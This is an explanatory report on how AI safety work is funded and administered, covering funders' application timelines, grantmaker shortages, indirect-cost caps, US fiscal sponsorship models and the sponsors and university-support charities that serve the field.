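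Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on the first form. Those who passed that stage would need another two to six hours for a full proposal. Coefficient aimed to reply within three weeks at each stage, and then a grantmaker would investigate. First grants usually ran for one or two years.

These are the funder's own estimates, and they assume that the applicant already has a plan. If ten people each spent an hour on the first form and Coefficient invited three of them to spend six more hours each, the applicants would spend 28 hours in total for one grant, plus the winner's conversations with the grantmaker. That is far below the 400 hours in the earlier example. However, the contest model gives a reason to doubt that people stop after an hour when a million dollars is at stake, and no one seems to have surveyed AI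 safety applicants about how long they spend.

The model also fits Coefficient less well than it fits a public agency. The governance call set no maximum number of grants, and Coefficient intended to fund every application above its bar. Under that rule, applicants gain nothing by outdoing each other. But staff time limits how many applications Coefficient can investigate, so applicants may still be competing for staff attention.

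*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, covers the other main sources of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone Commons is a new scheme that uses the same selection process but tries to make it less time-consuming. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Manifund is an online platform where "regrantors" each have a budget to award as they see fit.

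| Funder | Time to a decision | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical call | Two weeks for the first form, then about two months from the full proposal | $50,000 to $5 million |
| Coefficient Giving, governance call | Up to three weeks for each form, then an investigation | Typically $200,000 to $2 million a year at first |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Rounds closed April to July 2026, with results due September to November | About $390,000 on average in 2025 |
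| Lightcone Commons | Two months in the first round | About $20 million in total expected in 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Possible delays during a "transitional period" | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| Manifund | Sometimes days | About $26,000 on average in 2025 |

The delays matter most to people with no reserves. A nonprofit with a year's money in the bank can wait five months for an answer, but an independent researcher whose grant ends in June may have to take another job. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants suited to such researchers, is the funder that warns of delays.

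### After the funder says yes

A successful applicant still has to wait for payment. Some funders will pay only certain kinds of charity, and even more flexible funders must make legal checks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, checking an American public charity usually requires only a search of the IRS database. A foreign nonprofit has to send its founding documents and the names of its leaders, and this process commonly takes 45 to 90 days.

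A London nonprofit that applies to a call like the one on governance might wait three weeks for a reply, spend a week on the full proposal and wait three more weeks. If the investigation then takes four weeks and the legal checks take 90 days, the money arrives about 24 weeks after the first form, though the forms might have taken only seven hours. Over 99 per cent of the grants that Coefficient recommends go through, but a cautious director would not hire anyone on a recommendation alone. By default, spending from before the grant's start date also doesn't count towards it.

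Restrictions on spending can also keep organisations from improving their administration. A general support grant can go on whatever an organisation needs, including a bookkeeper. A restricted grant must go on the agreed project, and the organisation has to return what it hasn't spent or committed by the end date, or ask for an extension. Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support in its governance call, because a whole organisation is harder to assess than one project. New organisations often have the weakest administration, but they also have the shortest track records, so they are the least likely to get general support they could spend on improving it.

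Coefficient Giving also limits indirect costs, which are general running costs that don't belong to a specific project. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps them at 10 per cent of direct costs for universities, so a grant with $100 of direct costs could include up to $10 more for indirect costs. Other organisations typically get up to 15 per cent.

The limits help professors but hurt small nonprofits. Universities often charge outside funders more than 10 per cent for overhead, so the cap leaves a professor with more money for research. A small nonprofit has no central offices to rely on. If the three researchers in California received their $600,000 as a restricted grant with a 15 per cent limit, they could spend at most about $78,000 on general running costs. Rent, insurance and accounting would use up much of that before they hired an administrator. They might be able to budget some of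 these costs as part of the project, but somebody would have to work out which ones and justify the choice.

Reporting requirements vary with the type of grant. Coefficient Giving mostly follows its grantees' progress through phone calls and direct questions. But it sends some of its money through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which has to collect reports on certain grants to meet its own legal duties. Coefficient's staff typically don't see those reports or use them when deciding on renewals, so they advise grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. Because the law requires these reports, a more generous funder couldn't simply abolish them.

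Academic researchers complain of similar tasks. Those interviewed for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort*, a study of health research funding in Britain, described giving their finance offices advance notice, getting the costs right because budgets were hard to change later, and collecting approvals. Many found the procedures time-consuming but not unnecessary.

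### A few dozen people deciding

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. The funder bulletin lists more than 100 staff, 70 of them at Coefficient, but that count probably includes people who don't assess grants. Zurek also thinks Coefficient supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. An applicant that Coefficient rejects, or doesn't have time to assess, has few other funders to approach.

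Grantmakers themselves say they are overstretched. In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. He is a managing director there and was advertising for staff, but his account of the queue is useful because it is unflattering to his employer. He wrote that some organisations were waiting for Coefficient to consider renewing or expanding their grants, which it lacked the staff to do soon. Others had found new uses for money shortly after receiving a grant, but his team didn't have the capacity to review each grantee again every few months.

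When grantmakers are short of time, applicants have to do more of the work. They need to explain their whole case in writing because grantmakers don't have time to ask questions. Coefficient did not plan to give feedback on most of the initial forms submitted to its governance funding call, so rejected applicants would have to guess what to change. A group that can't count on prompt renewal will also apply to other funders, each with its own questions and schedule.

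*What's wrong with grantmaking* makes the broader complaint that applicants have to work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it and show that they are the right people to carry it out, and that the grantmaker then has to judge all of this together. The post proposes that strategists do the first two jobs and publish the plans, so that applicants only have to show they can run one. This would save time for people who are good at running projects, but it would suit researchers with original ideas less well, since their projects wouldn't be among the published plans.

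Some of the shortage comes from how funders choose to use their staff. Coefficient closed its governance call in January 2026 so that staff could look for gaps and recruit founders to fill them. Muehlhauser says this work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. It may well produce better projects, but it leaves fewer staff to read applications.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post raised a strong objection, pointing to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund hires people temporarily, at times including the commenter, and within a month or two they direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop. The commenter also named five organisations that could each use another $10 million.

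Muehlhauser replied that some organisations prefer not to depend on Coefficient, and that others would use extra money well, but not well enough to meet its standard. He also suspected that people with more time and knowledge would have rejected some of the fund's choices. His answer explains why money might not reach those five groups, but it doesn't show that slow investigation produces better grants. To find out, funders would have to compare the results of grants made quickly with those of grants made slowly.

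Another commenter divided the roughly 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers each, which seemed manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the ratio leaves out people who would join the field if they had funding, and that grantmakers also help recruit staff and improve plans. The commenter wasn't convinced and suggested that if money is plentiful, some grantmakers should perhaps do the work themselves.

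### If much more money arrives

Staff at AI companies own shares that may soon become easy to sell and give away. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the companies go public. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Both forecasts depend on the companies going public, and nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety.

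80,000 Hours thinks the field could receive about $5 billion a year, roughly as much as its best guess for all philanthropic funding of AI safety up to mid-2026. Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the article's author. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Distributing $5 billion a year would take about 167 grantmakers at the lower figure, or 50 at the higher one, which is about as many as the field has now.

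More money should raise applicants' chances, which reduces the waste in the contest model. But if funding grows faster than the number of grantmakers, they will have good reason to favour large grants, because checking a $5 million grant doesn't take 25 times as long as checking one for $200,000. Coefficient's governance call already suggested that projects needing less than $200,000 a year should ideally look elsewhere. Teams of three or four people could then wait as long as before while established organisations grow quickly. New donors who each design their own form would add to the paperwork.

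### Why funders check so carefully

Funders have good reasons for some of this scrutiny. Applicants present their work in the best light, so grantmakers check their claims with former colleagues and independent experts, according to 80,000 Hours. A project may still need money because other funders noticed something wrong with it. A 300-word form would not reveal, for instance, that an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at subordinates, an example 80,000 Hours blended from real cases.

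A bad grant can also do harm beyond the wasted money. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and saw it as a reason to be careful. But deciding slowly can do harm too. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a large AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thought Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

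### What funders have tried

Regranting is the quickest remedy so far. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with the equivalent of one full-time employee, according to the bulletin, while Coefficient made 226 with about 70. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Manifund's staff count excludes regrantors' time and Coefficient gave away more than 60 times as much money. Still, a regrantor who already knows an applicant can decide in days without asking for a long proposal. People outside the regrantors' circles are less likely to benefit.

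BlueDot Impact has also begun making fast grants to individuals and new projects. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, so a team that misses one deadline won't have to wait long for the next. Coefficient is training new grantmakers through a fellowship stream with MATS. According to the stream's description, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows will help lead investigations on a team that made over $150 million in grants in 2025.

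Longer grants would save established organisations more time than shorter forms. Suppose a group has four funders and spends 30 hours on each application and 10 on each annual report. With one-year grants, it spends 160 hours a year. With two-year grants, it makes half as many applications and spends 100 hours a year. Halving the length of the application would save as much only if it also halved the time the group spent on it. Longer grants would also let the group offer a new employee a job for more than a year.

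Coefficient usually limits first grants to one or two years because it wants evidence of success before committing more. That is reasonable for a new group, but less so for one it has funded several times, because a grantmaker will learn little from that group's next application. If such a group received three or four years of funding at once, with a phone call every few months, the grantmaker would have more time for applicants nobody had assessed yet.

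## The case for sharing a back office, and how fiscal sponsorship works

Even if funders shortened their forms and paid for three years at a time, every small team would still keep its own accounts, run payroll and file a tax return. Supporters of shared services think this duplication is needless. A group of three and a group of thirty each need a board, an annual return and a payroll system, so the smaller group spends far more on them per researcher.

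Suppose, with invented figures, that ten teams of four each spend 300 hours a year on tasks that every legal entity has, plus 25 hours per employee. Together they spend 4,000 hours. One organisation that took on all ten might need 900 hours for the legal-entity tasks, more than a single team's 300 because its accounts and audit would be larger. It would need the same 1,000 hours for the 40 employees, and perhaps 60 hours per team to check spending and answer questions. That makes 2,500 hours, a saving of 1,500. But if the checks and questions took 210 hours per team, the saving would disappear.

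Sharing also changes who does the work. Each team in this example has 400 hours of administration a year, which is too little to justify hiring an accountant, so a researcher does the administration. An organisation with 2,500 hours of it a year can employ an accountant and pay for some specialist help with employment law.

A team can share a back office by buying services from an operations agency or by working under a fiscal sponsor. An agency can be a firm or a nonprofit, and its clients remain separate legal entities. Sponsorship can remove more work, because a team that isn't a separate legal entity doesn't have to appoint a board or file a tax return, but the sponsor then has legal control. Convergence Analysis, an AI safety nonprofit, sponsors a handful of outside teams in this way.

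The evidence on how sponsorship works comes mainly from tax rulings, lawyers' guides and standards that sponsors wrote for themselves. It is better evidence of what sponsors should do than of what they usually do.

### Why the sponsor has to be in charge

Fiscal sponsorship arose because funders were reluctant to pay groups without 501(c)(3) status, so those groups looked for a charity that would take the money and pass it on. But as Colvin (1993) explains in *Fiscal Sponsorship*, if a donor gives money to a charity and earmarks it for a group that isn't tax-exempt, the IRS treats the gift as going straight to the group, and the donor can't deduct it. The gift is deductible only if the charity has complete control over the money and answers for its use.

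Colvin, a charity lawyer, objected to "fiscal agency", the older name for fiscal sponsorship, because an agent takes instructions from the person it represents, whereas a sponsor must be able to overrule the project.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) sets out how a charity can fund organizations that aren't tax-exempt without losing its own exemption. The charity must limit the money to specific projects that further its own charitable purposes, keep control and discretion over how the recipient uses it, and keep records of that use. A sponsor that pays every invoice without reading it therefore puts itself and the project at risk.

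No statute defines fiscal sponsorship. The term appears nowhere in the US tax code or Treasury regulations, according to a House Ways and Means Committee summary, *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would add it to the code. Under the version in the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026), sponsors would have to report the parties, amounts and activities for each arrangement. A sponsor that raised money for a non-exempt recipient and failed to control its use would owe a 20 per cent tax on the amount transferred. On a $500,000 transfer, the sponsor would owe $100,000, and a manager who knowingly approved it would owe up to $10,000. The rules would apply to tax years beginning after 2027.

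The bill had not become law by August 2026, when the law firm Adler & Colvin described it in *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026). Its supporters worry about bad actors who hide behind sponsors, while nonprofit leaders want Congress to withdraw it and work with them to clarify its wording. *Three decades of building fiscal sponsorship using established legal models* (Colvin, 2026) argues against any legal definition of "fiscal sponsorship" because each form already rests on its own precedents. Colvin is helping to defend fiscal sponsorship from what he regards as political attacks.

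### Six models

Colvin developed his classification with a group of San Francisco funders and charities in the early 1990s and revised it with Stephanie Petit in 2019. *The Models*, a summary of the 2019 edition, lists six models in order of how financially independent the project is, from least to most.

| Model | What the project is | Who receives donations |
|---|---|---|
| A, direct project | Part of the sponsor | Sponsor |
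| B, independent contractor | The sponsor's project, which a contractor carries out | Sponsor |
| C, preapproved grant | A separate body that receives grants from the sponsor | Sponsor |
| D, group exemption | A separate body that is exempt through its link to the sponsor | Project |
| L, limited liability company | A company that the sponsor owns | Project's company |
| F, technical assistance | An independent charity that gets administrative help | Project |

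Sponsors can combine these models. Models A and C are the most common, according to *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide from Northeastern University School of Law's legal clinic. The two models divide the work very differently.

### Model A

A Model A project has no legal existence of its own. Researchers who join become the sponsor's employees, and the sponsor pays their suppliers directly. The sponsor also owns the money they raise, the equipment they buy, and any copyrights in their work.

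The sponsor is liable for the project as it is for its other programmes, so it needs to see commitments before anyone makes them. Under the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship*, the sponsor should review and sign every contract and lease. The sponsor's board is also the project's highest authority, although the project may have an advisory group.

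Researchers can still commit the sponsor by accident. Colvin warns that a promise in a funding proposal may bind the sponsor even if the person who made it isn't yet on the payroll. A careful sponsor will want to read proposals before they go out, so a team that writes one the night before a deadline may not get approval in time.

The researchers still choose their day-to-day activities, and they can usually keep their own name and web domain, as Mondaq notes. The sponsor can meet the tax rules on control fairly easily because its own employees do the work. Colvin considers Model A the form least exposed to IRS challenge.

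The main legal weakness is that all the projects belong to one entity, so a large claim against one could threaten the others. Participants in *More centralisation*, a forum debate about shared organisations, noted that keeping donors' restricted money in separate funds gives some protection in many jurisdictions. But they thought one project could plausibly incur a liability that exceeded the insurance and used up the other projects' assets.

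### Model C

In Model C, the project is a separate person or organisation, and the sponsor makes grants to it. The project first sends the sponsor a written request describing a specific programme. If the sponsor's board decides that the programme furthers the sponsor's own charitable purposes, the two sides sign a grant agreement. Fundraising should begin only after the agreement is signed.

Funders must be told in writing that the sponsor keeps control of the money. The sponsor records each donation as its own income, then pays it to the project as a grant. The project reports to the sponsor on its spending and progress. In many arrangements it must also request each instalment, according to the *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020) from NYLPI, a public interest law group in New York.

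The sponsor has to choose the project before a donor does. If the sponsor merely forwards the money, the donor can lose the tax deduction, and the sponsor may lose its own tax exemption. A private foundation that made the grant must supervise it as closely as if it had paid the project directly.

In Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship*, a charity lawyer advises that individuals may raise money as the sponsor's agents, but the grantee organisation usually shouldn't, because it would be raising money for itself. The lawyer also says Model C sponsors typically can't give general support, because charity law doesn't otherwise bind the recipient. Some sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, which is hard on a team without savings.

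Under federal tax law, the sponsor must be free to redirect the money, but under state charity law it may have to honour the purpose for which donors gave. Colvin's solution is a grant agreement with performance conditions. If the project fails to meet them, the sponsor can take the money back and give it to someone else who can finish the same work, so it still serves the donors' purpose.

The project handles everything else, including employing staff, signing contracts, buying insurance, filing tax returns and paying its debts. It also normally owns what it produces, which is why filmmakers tend to prefer this model, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Films*. A safety group that wants to own its software might prefer it for the same reason. The sponsor's liability is mostly limited to selecting the grantee properly and monitoring the grant.

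Model C therefore gives a team access to funders but not much of a back office. The team still has to handle payroll and accounts, and now has to report to the sponsor as well. Fees reflect this difference, typically running from 10 to 15 per cent for Model A and 4 to 9 per cent for Model C, according to Northeastern University School of Law. The case for fiscal sponsorship as a way to save researchers' time is therefore a case for Model A or something close to it. At least two charity lawyers would like to reserve the term "fiscal sponsorship" for Model A.

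### A company inside the sponsor

Model L is partly a response to shared liability. The sponsor sets up a limited liability company for the project and is its only owner. For federal tax purposes the company counts as part of the sponsor, so it doesn't need to apply for its own exemption. It can accept deductible donations in its own name. Because it is a separate legal entity, it can also shield the sponsor from claims arising from the project.

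A separate company might suit a project with unusual risks, such as one that tests other organisations' computer systems. But registering the company and keeping its records separate adds back some of the administration that sharing was meant to remove. H.R. 9721 would also treat such a company as separate from its owner for the new reporting rules.

### One grant through a Model A sponsor

The three researchers in California could avoid the wait for tax exemption by starting under a Model A sponsor. According to Colvin's website, sponsored projects can sometimes begin within days. Suppose a sponsor has read their written plan, its board has approved the project, and the researchers have signed an agreement with a 10 per cent fee. They now want $500,000 from a private foundation for a year's work.

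The researchers find the foundation, write the proposal and draft the budget. The sponsor supplies its legal name, tax number and accounts, checks that it can meet the proposal's commitments, and submits or signs the application as the legal applicant. Sponsorship does not shorten the proposal, and the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors expects project leaders to do most of the fundraising.

If the foundation agrees, it signs a grant agreement with the sponsor and pays the $500,000 into the sponsor's bank account. The sponsor issues the receipt and records the conditions. The researchers should read the conditions too, since they will have to do the work.

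The sponsor then moves $50,000 to its own running costs. Colvin points out that this isn't strictly a charge to the project, because the money already belongs to the sponsor. The researchers have to plan around the remaining $450,000. They also need to check the funder's rules before they apply. If a funder counts the fee as an indirect cost and caps those at 15 per cent of direct costs, as Coefficient Giving typically does for nonprofits, a $50,000 fee is within the cap, at about 11 per cent of $450,000. A 15 per cent fee would exceed the cap, because it would take $75,000, nearly 18 per cent of the remaining $425,000.

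The sponsor records the $450,000 in a separate fund for the project, but the money's protection comes from promises to the donor. In *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026), the trade publication Nonprofit Brief explains that a line in the accounts isn't a legal restriction if nobody promised anything. The researchers should make sure that the proposal and grant agreement name their research as the purpose, so that the sponsor can't lawfully spend the money on another project. If it does, the state attorney general can step in, but the researchers can't force the attorney general to act.

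The team budgets a salary of $120,000 for each of the two researchers in the United States, plus 20 per cent for employer taxes and benefits, for a total of $288,000. The colleague in Toronto will receive $110,000 as a contractor. That leaves $52,000 for computing and travel. The sponsor runs payroll, withholds tax, provides insurance and files the employment returns. It would also normally act as the employer for the foreign graduate's visa, and its years of accounts make it easier to prove that it can pay the wage.

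The sponsor also signs the agreement with the colleague in Toronto, so it is responsible for determining the colleague's employment status. The researchers still choose whom to hire, within the sponsor's employment policies, and supervise the work.

In March one of the researchers pays $600 for a flight to a conference. She keeps the receipt, records the purpose of the trip and chooses which grant to charge. The project leader approves the claim, and the sponsor checks it against the budget and its travel policy before reimbursing her. The sponsor would pay a large cloud computing bill directly, but a researcher would still have to confirm that the team had used the service.

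At the end of the year, the foundation wants a report. The researchers describe what they did and found. The sponsor prepares the financial statement from its ledger, explains any differences from the budget with the team's help, and makes sure the foundation gets both parts. It also includes the grant in its own audit and Form 990. Teams with several funders benefit most from this help, provided the sponsor can produce separate accounts for each grant, as the network's standards recommend.

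### What the agreement has to settle

Because the law doesn't define fiscal sponsorship, the contract largely determines the terms. Yet Business Law Today reports that some projects enter Model A arrangements without a written agreement.

For everyday work, the most useful clauses cover who can approve spending and how quickly. A team that has to wait a week for a signature to buy extra computing before a paper deadline can lose the chance to run an experiment. The agreement should also specify whether the fee applies to all income or only to donations, and whether the project pays extra for expenses such as legal advice or insurance. Project leaders also need regular accounts, because they may hire somebody they can't afford if they see their balance only twice a year.

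Intellectual property is harder to settle. The sponsor normally holds copyrights, contact lists and similar assets for the project's purposes. *The importance of having a real fiscal sponsorship agreement* warns that the legal default after termination may not suit everyone, and that not all template agreements address it. A safety group would need to list its code, datasets, trained models and online accounts. Ownership matters less for code published under an open licence, because the researchers can keep using it wherever they go, but this doesn't help with unpublished work.

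The sponsors' guidelines for Model A also describe the project's work as available to the public or the charitable sector. Safety researchers sometimes find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Because the sponsor has final legal authority, researchers should agree with it in advance on who decides whether to publish such a result.

The terms for leaving a sponsor are easiest to negotiate before anybody wants to leave. When a project leaves to become or join another legal entity (a spin-out), its money doesn't automatically go with it. Nonprofit Brief describes the transfer from a Model A sponsor as a discretionary grant, so the recipient must be able to accept charitable money for the same purposes. Established sponsors normally let a project take its assets, but the project should get that agreement in writing.

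Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, a guide to leaving a sponsor, recommends an agreement that lists the cash, equipment, mailing lists, other intellectual property, leases and contracts to be transferred. Some funders must consent before their unspent money can be transferred. Staff need new employment contracts, and anyone on an employer-sponsored visa may need a new petition.

At the IRS processing times of early 2026, a team that wanted to leave its sponsor on 1 January with its own tax exemption should file the full application by late June. Even then, it would have a one in five chance of still waiting on 1 January. If the team had already given notice, it might have to find a second sponsor to hold its money in the meantime.

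### Fiscal hosting in the United Kingdom

British organisations more often call the arrangement fiscal hosting. The Social Change Nest's *Looking for a UK Fiscal Sponsor?* explains that funders often want a registered charity or a bank account, which an informal group doesn't have. The Social Change Nest is a host, and says it has moved more than £37 million to over 700 groups since 2020.

The host holds the group's money and takes legal responsibility for it. It can also sign grant agreements for the group and report on the spending, according to The Social Change Nest's *What is fiscal hosting?* The group doesn't have to incorporate, although incorporated groups can use a host too.

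American sponsorship depends on section 501(c)(3) and the rules on tax-deductible gifts, which don't govern a British host. The Social Change Nest uses "fiscal host", "fiscal sponsor" and "fiscal agent" as names for the same practice, but an American lawyer would distinguish a sponsor from an agent. A British team can't tell from the word "hosting" who will employ its staff or own its code, so it has to check the contract.

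If the host is a charity, British charity law imposes some similar duties. The solicitors Pritchard and Glover explain that money given for a specific purpose becomes a restricted fund, which the charity must spend on that purpose. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also expects trustees to check their partners and verify how those partners use the money (*Chapter 2 due diligence, monitoring and end use of funds*).

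A London team with an American funder could choose a sponsor in either country. An American public charity would usually spare the funder the 45 to 90 days that Coefficient Giving allows for checking a foreign nonprofit. But it would have to pay people in Britain, which raises the same questions about employment status as paying the colleague in Toronto. A British sponsor that offered payroll could employ the team locally, and the checks might go faster if the funder had paid that sponsor before.

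## Who provides shared services to AI safety projects

An AI safety team that wants to outsource its back-office work can choose among at least five fiscal sponsors working in or near the field. Those that publish their fees charge between 5 and 10 per cent. University groups can get free help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and teams with their own legal entity can hire an operations agency such as Impact Ops.

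The evidence on these providers comes mostly from their own websites and announcements, and from the public tax returns of the American charities among them. These sources are good for prices and income but much weaker on whether clients save time. The only attempt to measure the benefits seems to be a survey that BERI sent to people it had helped.

*Founder Toolkit*, an online directory for people starting AI safety organisations, still listed Ashgro, Rethink Priorities, SparkWell, Beacon and BERI as fiscal sponsors in May 2026. Convergence Analysis was not on that list but is inviting applications.

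### Fiscal sponsors

Ashgro specialises in AI safety and generally offers Model A sponsorship. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, the fee is typically 5 to 10 per cent of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. Ashgro handles accounting and legal and tax compliance, and project leaders can check their remaining funds on a web portal. It is an American charity but can work with projects in most countries.

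Ashgro's examples of suitable clients are an independent researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy group. Ashgro is a public charity, so it can't support candidates for office and can put only limited effort into influencing legislation. A governance group that mainly wants to campaign for a bill would therefore be a poor fit, but one that publishes non-partisan policy research would be suitable.

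The IRS recognised Ashgro as tax-exempt in January 2023, according to Holdings' *Ashgro Inc*. Lucidodata's *Ashgro Inc* gives its revenue that year as $2.1 million, citing Ashgro's Form 990, and Intellispect's *Ashgro Inc* lists three employees. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc* shows from the next filing that revenue doubled to $4.2 million in 2024.

Most of this revenue presumably belongs to the projects. If Ashgro took 5 to 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, it had $210,000 to $420,000 for its own running costs, which would pay for only a few people. One grant of almost $1.2 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation accounts for more than half of the increase, so the number of projects may have grown much less than the revenue.

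The filings partly support Ashgro's claim that sponsorship makes more funding available. Many donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes) will pay only public charities. Grantable traces $2.9 million in grants to Ashgro in 2023 and 2024, including about $1.6 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which both manage donor-advised funds. Some of those donors might have found another way to pay, but a team without a legal entity would have had trouble taking their money directly.

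Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, offers a longer list of services through its Special Projects programme. In 2023 the programme had five full-time-equivalent staff and sponsored seven projects, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI.

The Special Projects team could hire a project's staff through Rethink's American or British entity. In many other countries it could use an employer of record, a company that legally employs people on another organisation's behalf. It also offered to apply for work visas, run hiring rounds, train managers and plan events. It would review a project's grant applications but not write them or speak to funders on the project's behalf. Rethink charged for these services but did not advertise a price. It was still sponsoring Apollo in 2024, when BERI recorded a $16,000 grant to Rethink as Apollo's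 sponsor.

Sponsors mostly rely on testimonials to show that they save time. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch wrote that Special Projects had saved Epoch "hundreds of hours" of operations work, and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without the team. The coordinator of AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, says Ashgro made the site possible by dealing with bureaucracy and working out how to pay a global team. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research group Timaeus, praises Ashgro's knowledge and quick replies.

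The providers chose which clients to quote. Sevilla comes closest to giving a number, but he doesn't say what period it covers or subtract the time Epoch spent dealing with its sponsor. Three hundred hours in a year would be about 15 per cent of a full-time job, and 900 would be nearly half of one.

Convergence Analysis hosts outside teams alongside its own research programmes. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a fee of about 7 per cent of a programme's spending. The organisation wants programmes that will start within six months, have strong funding prospects and spend at least $100,000 a year. It promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call and warns that a refusal often just means it has no capacity.

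The minimum makes sense for Convergence, since 7 per cent of $100,000 is $7,000, which pays for about two hours of work a week if staff time costs $70 an hour. But the minimum rules out an independent researcher living on a $60,000 grant, who has no colleagues to share the paperwork with.

SparkWell, run by the American nonprofit Anti Entropy, hosts projects for 6, 12 or 24 months, after which they are meant to become independent organisations. Because the term is fixed, a project has to plan its spin-out from the start. While enrolled, it gets tax-exempt status through Anti Entropy, a bank account, a company card and a mentor. Anti Entropy charges 7 per cent of the funds the project raises or receives during that time. In 2025 SparkWell had six projects, including AI Safety Brazil, but others worked on fish welfare and lung disease, so its record provides little evidence about AI safety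 research.

Beacon is newer and has much less of a public record. An earlier copy of the *Founder Toolkit* described it as a new fiscal sponsor that shields researchers from bureaucracy. The directory gives neither a price nor a list of clients, so a team would have to ask Beacon for both, and for references. A team could also use a general sponsor from outside the field, such as Players Philanthropy Fund, which is in the same directory and has more than 600 projects.

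| Sponsor | Fee | Minimum size | Main services | Examples of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | None stated | Accounts, compliance, employment, online balance | AISafety.info, Timaeus |
| Rethink Priorities | Charges a fee; amount not stated | None stated | Accounts, employment, visas, hiring rounds, events | Apollo Research and Epoch in 2023 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $100,000 a year | Accounts, payroll, filings, regular reports | Modeling Cooperation, Technologies for Pandemic Defense |
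| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised or received | None stated | Accounts, employment, mentoring, help to become independent | AI Safety Brazil |
| Beacon | Not stated | None stated | Sponsorship and administrative support | Not stated |

These percentages apply to different sums. If the three researchers in California receive $500,000 and spend all of it, including the sponsor's fee, Ashgro would charge between $25,000 and $50,000, and SparkWell would charge $35,000. Convergence would charge about $33,000, which is 7 per cent of the remaining $467,000.

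The difference matters more if the team leaves early. Suppose it spends $300,000 on its work and then moves the rest to a new charity. A 7 per cent fee is still $35,000 if charged on receipts, but $21,000 if charged on spending, unless the sponsor counts the transfer as spending.

### Support for university groups

A university group has to follow the university's rules on hiring and purchasing. Suppose a professor needs a software engineer for four months to finish an experiment before a conference deadline. The university may have to create a post, approve the pay and advertise it, which could take most of the four months. An outside charity could sign a contract with the engineer that week and pay the engineer directly.

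BERI does this kind of work without charging the group, and donors cover the costs. It says it helps with tasks that are difficult or impossible to do through a university's own administration. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $70,000 so that BERI could take on more groups in 2024. Donors can also fund a single event through BERI. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $56,915 for a workshop on technical AI governance at a machine learning conference in Vancouver, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2025).

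Andrew Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017. In its first grant proposal, BERI (2017) asked for $403,890 to pay a core team and hire staff to work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It had 14 university collaborations in January 2022 and, by its own count, 37 two years later.

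According to its Form 990 for 2024, which the website Siviq republishes, BERI had 36 employees and spent $7.6 million. About $3.7 million of that went to its main university programme, which supported groups at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Princeton and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. BERI as a whole spent $1.2 million on travel and $287,000 on information technology, and it owned equipment that had cost about $709,000.

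BERI classed only 5 per cent of its spending as management. That figure doesn't show whether its administration is cheap, because BERI's programme is to provide administration for university groups, and most of the spending on that counts as programme spending.

BERI spent another $3.2 million on MATS, which seems to have been moving out of BERI at the time. BERI's largest grant that year, $1.5 million, went to MATS Research, a separate charity. So BERI has experience both supporting professors and housing a project until it grows large enough to leave.

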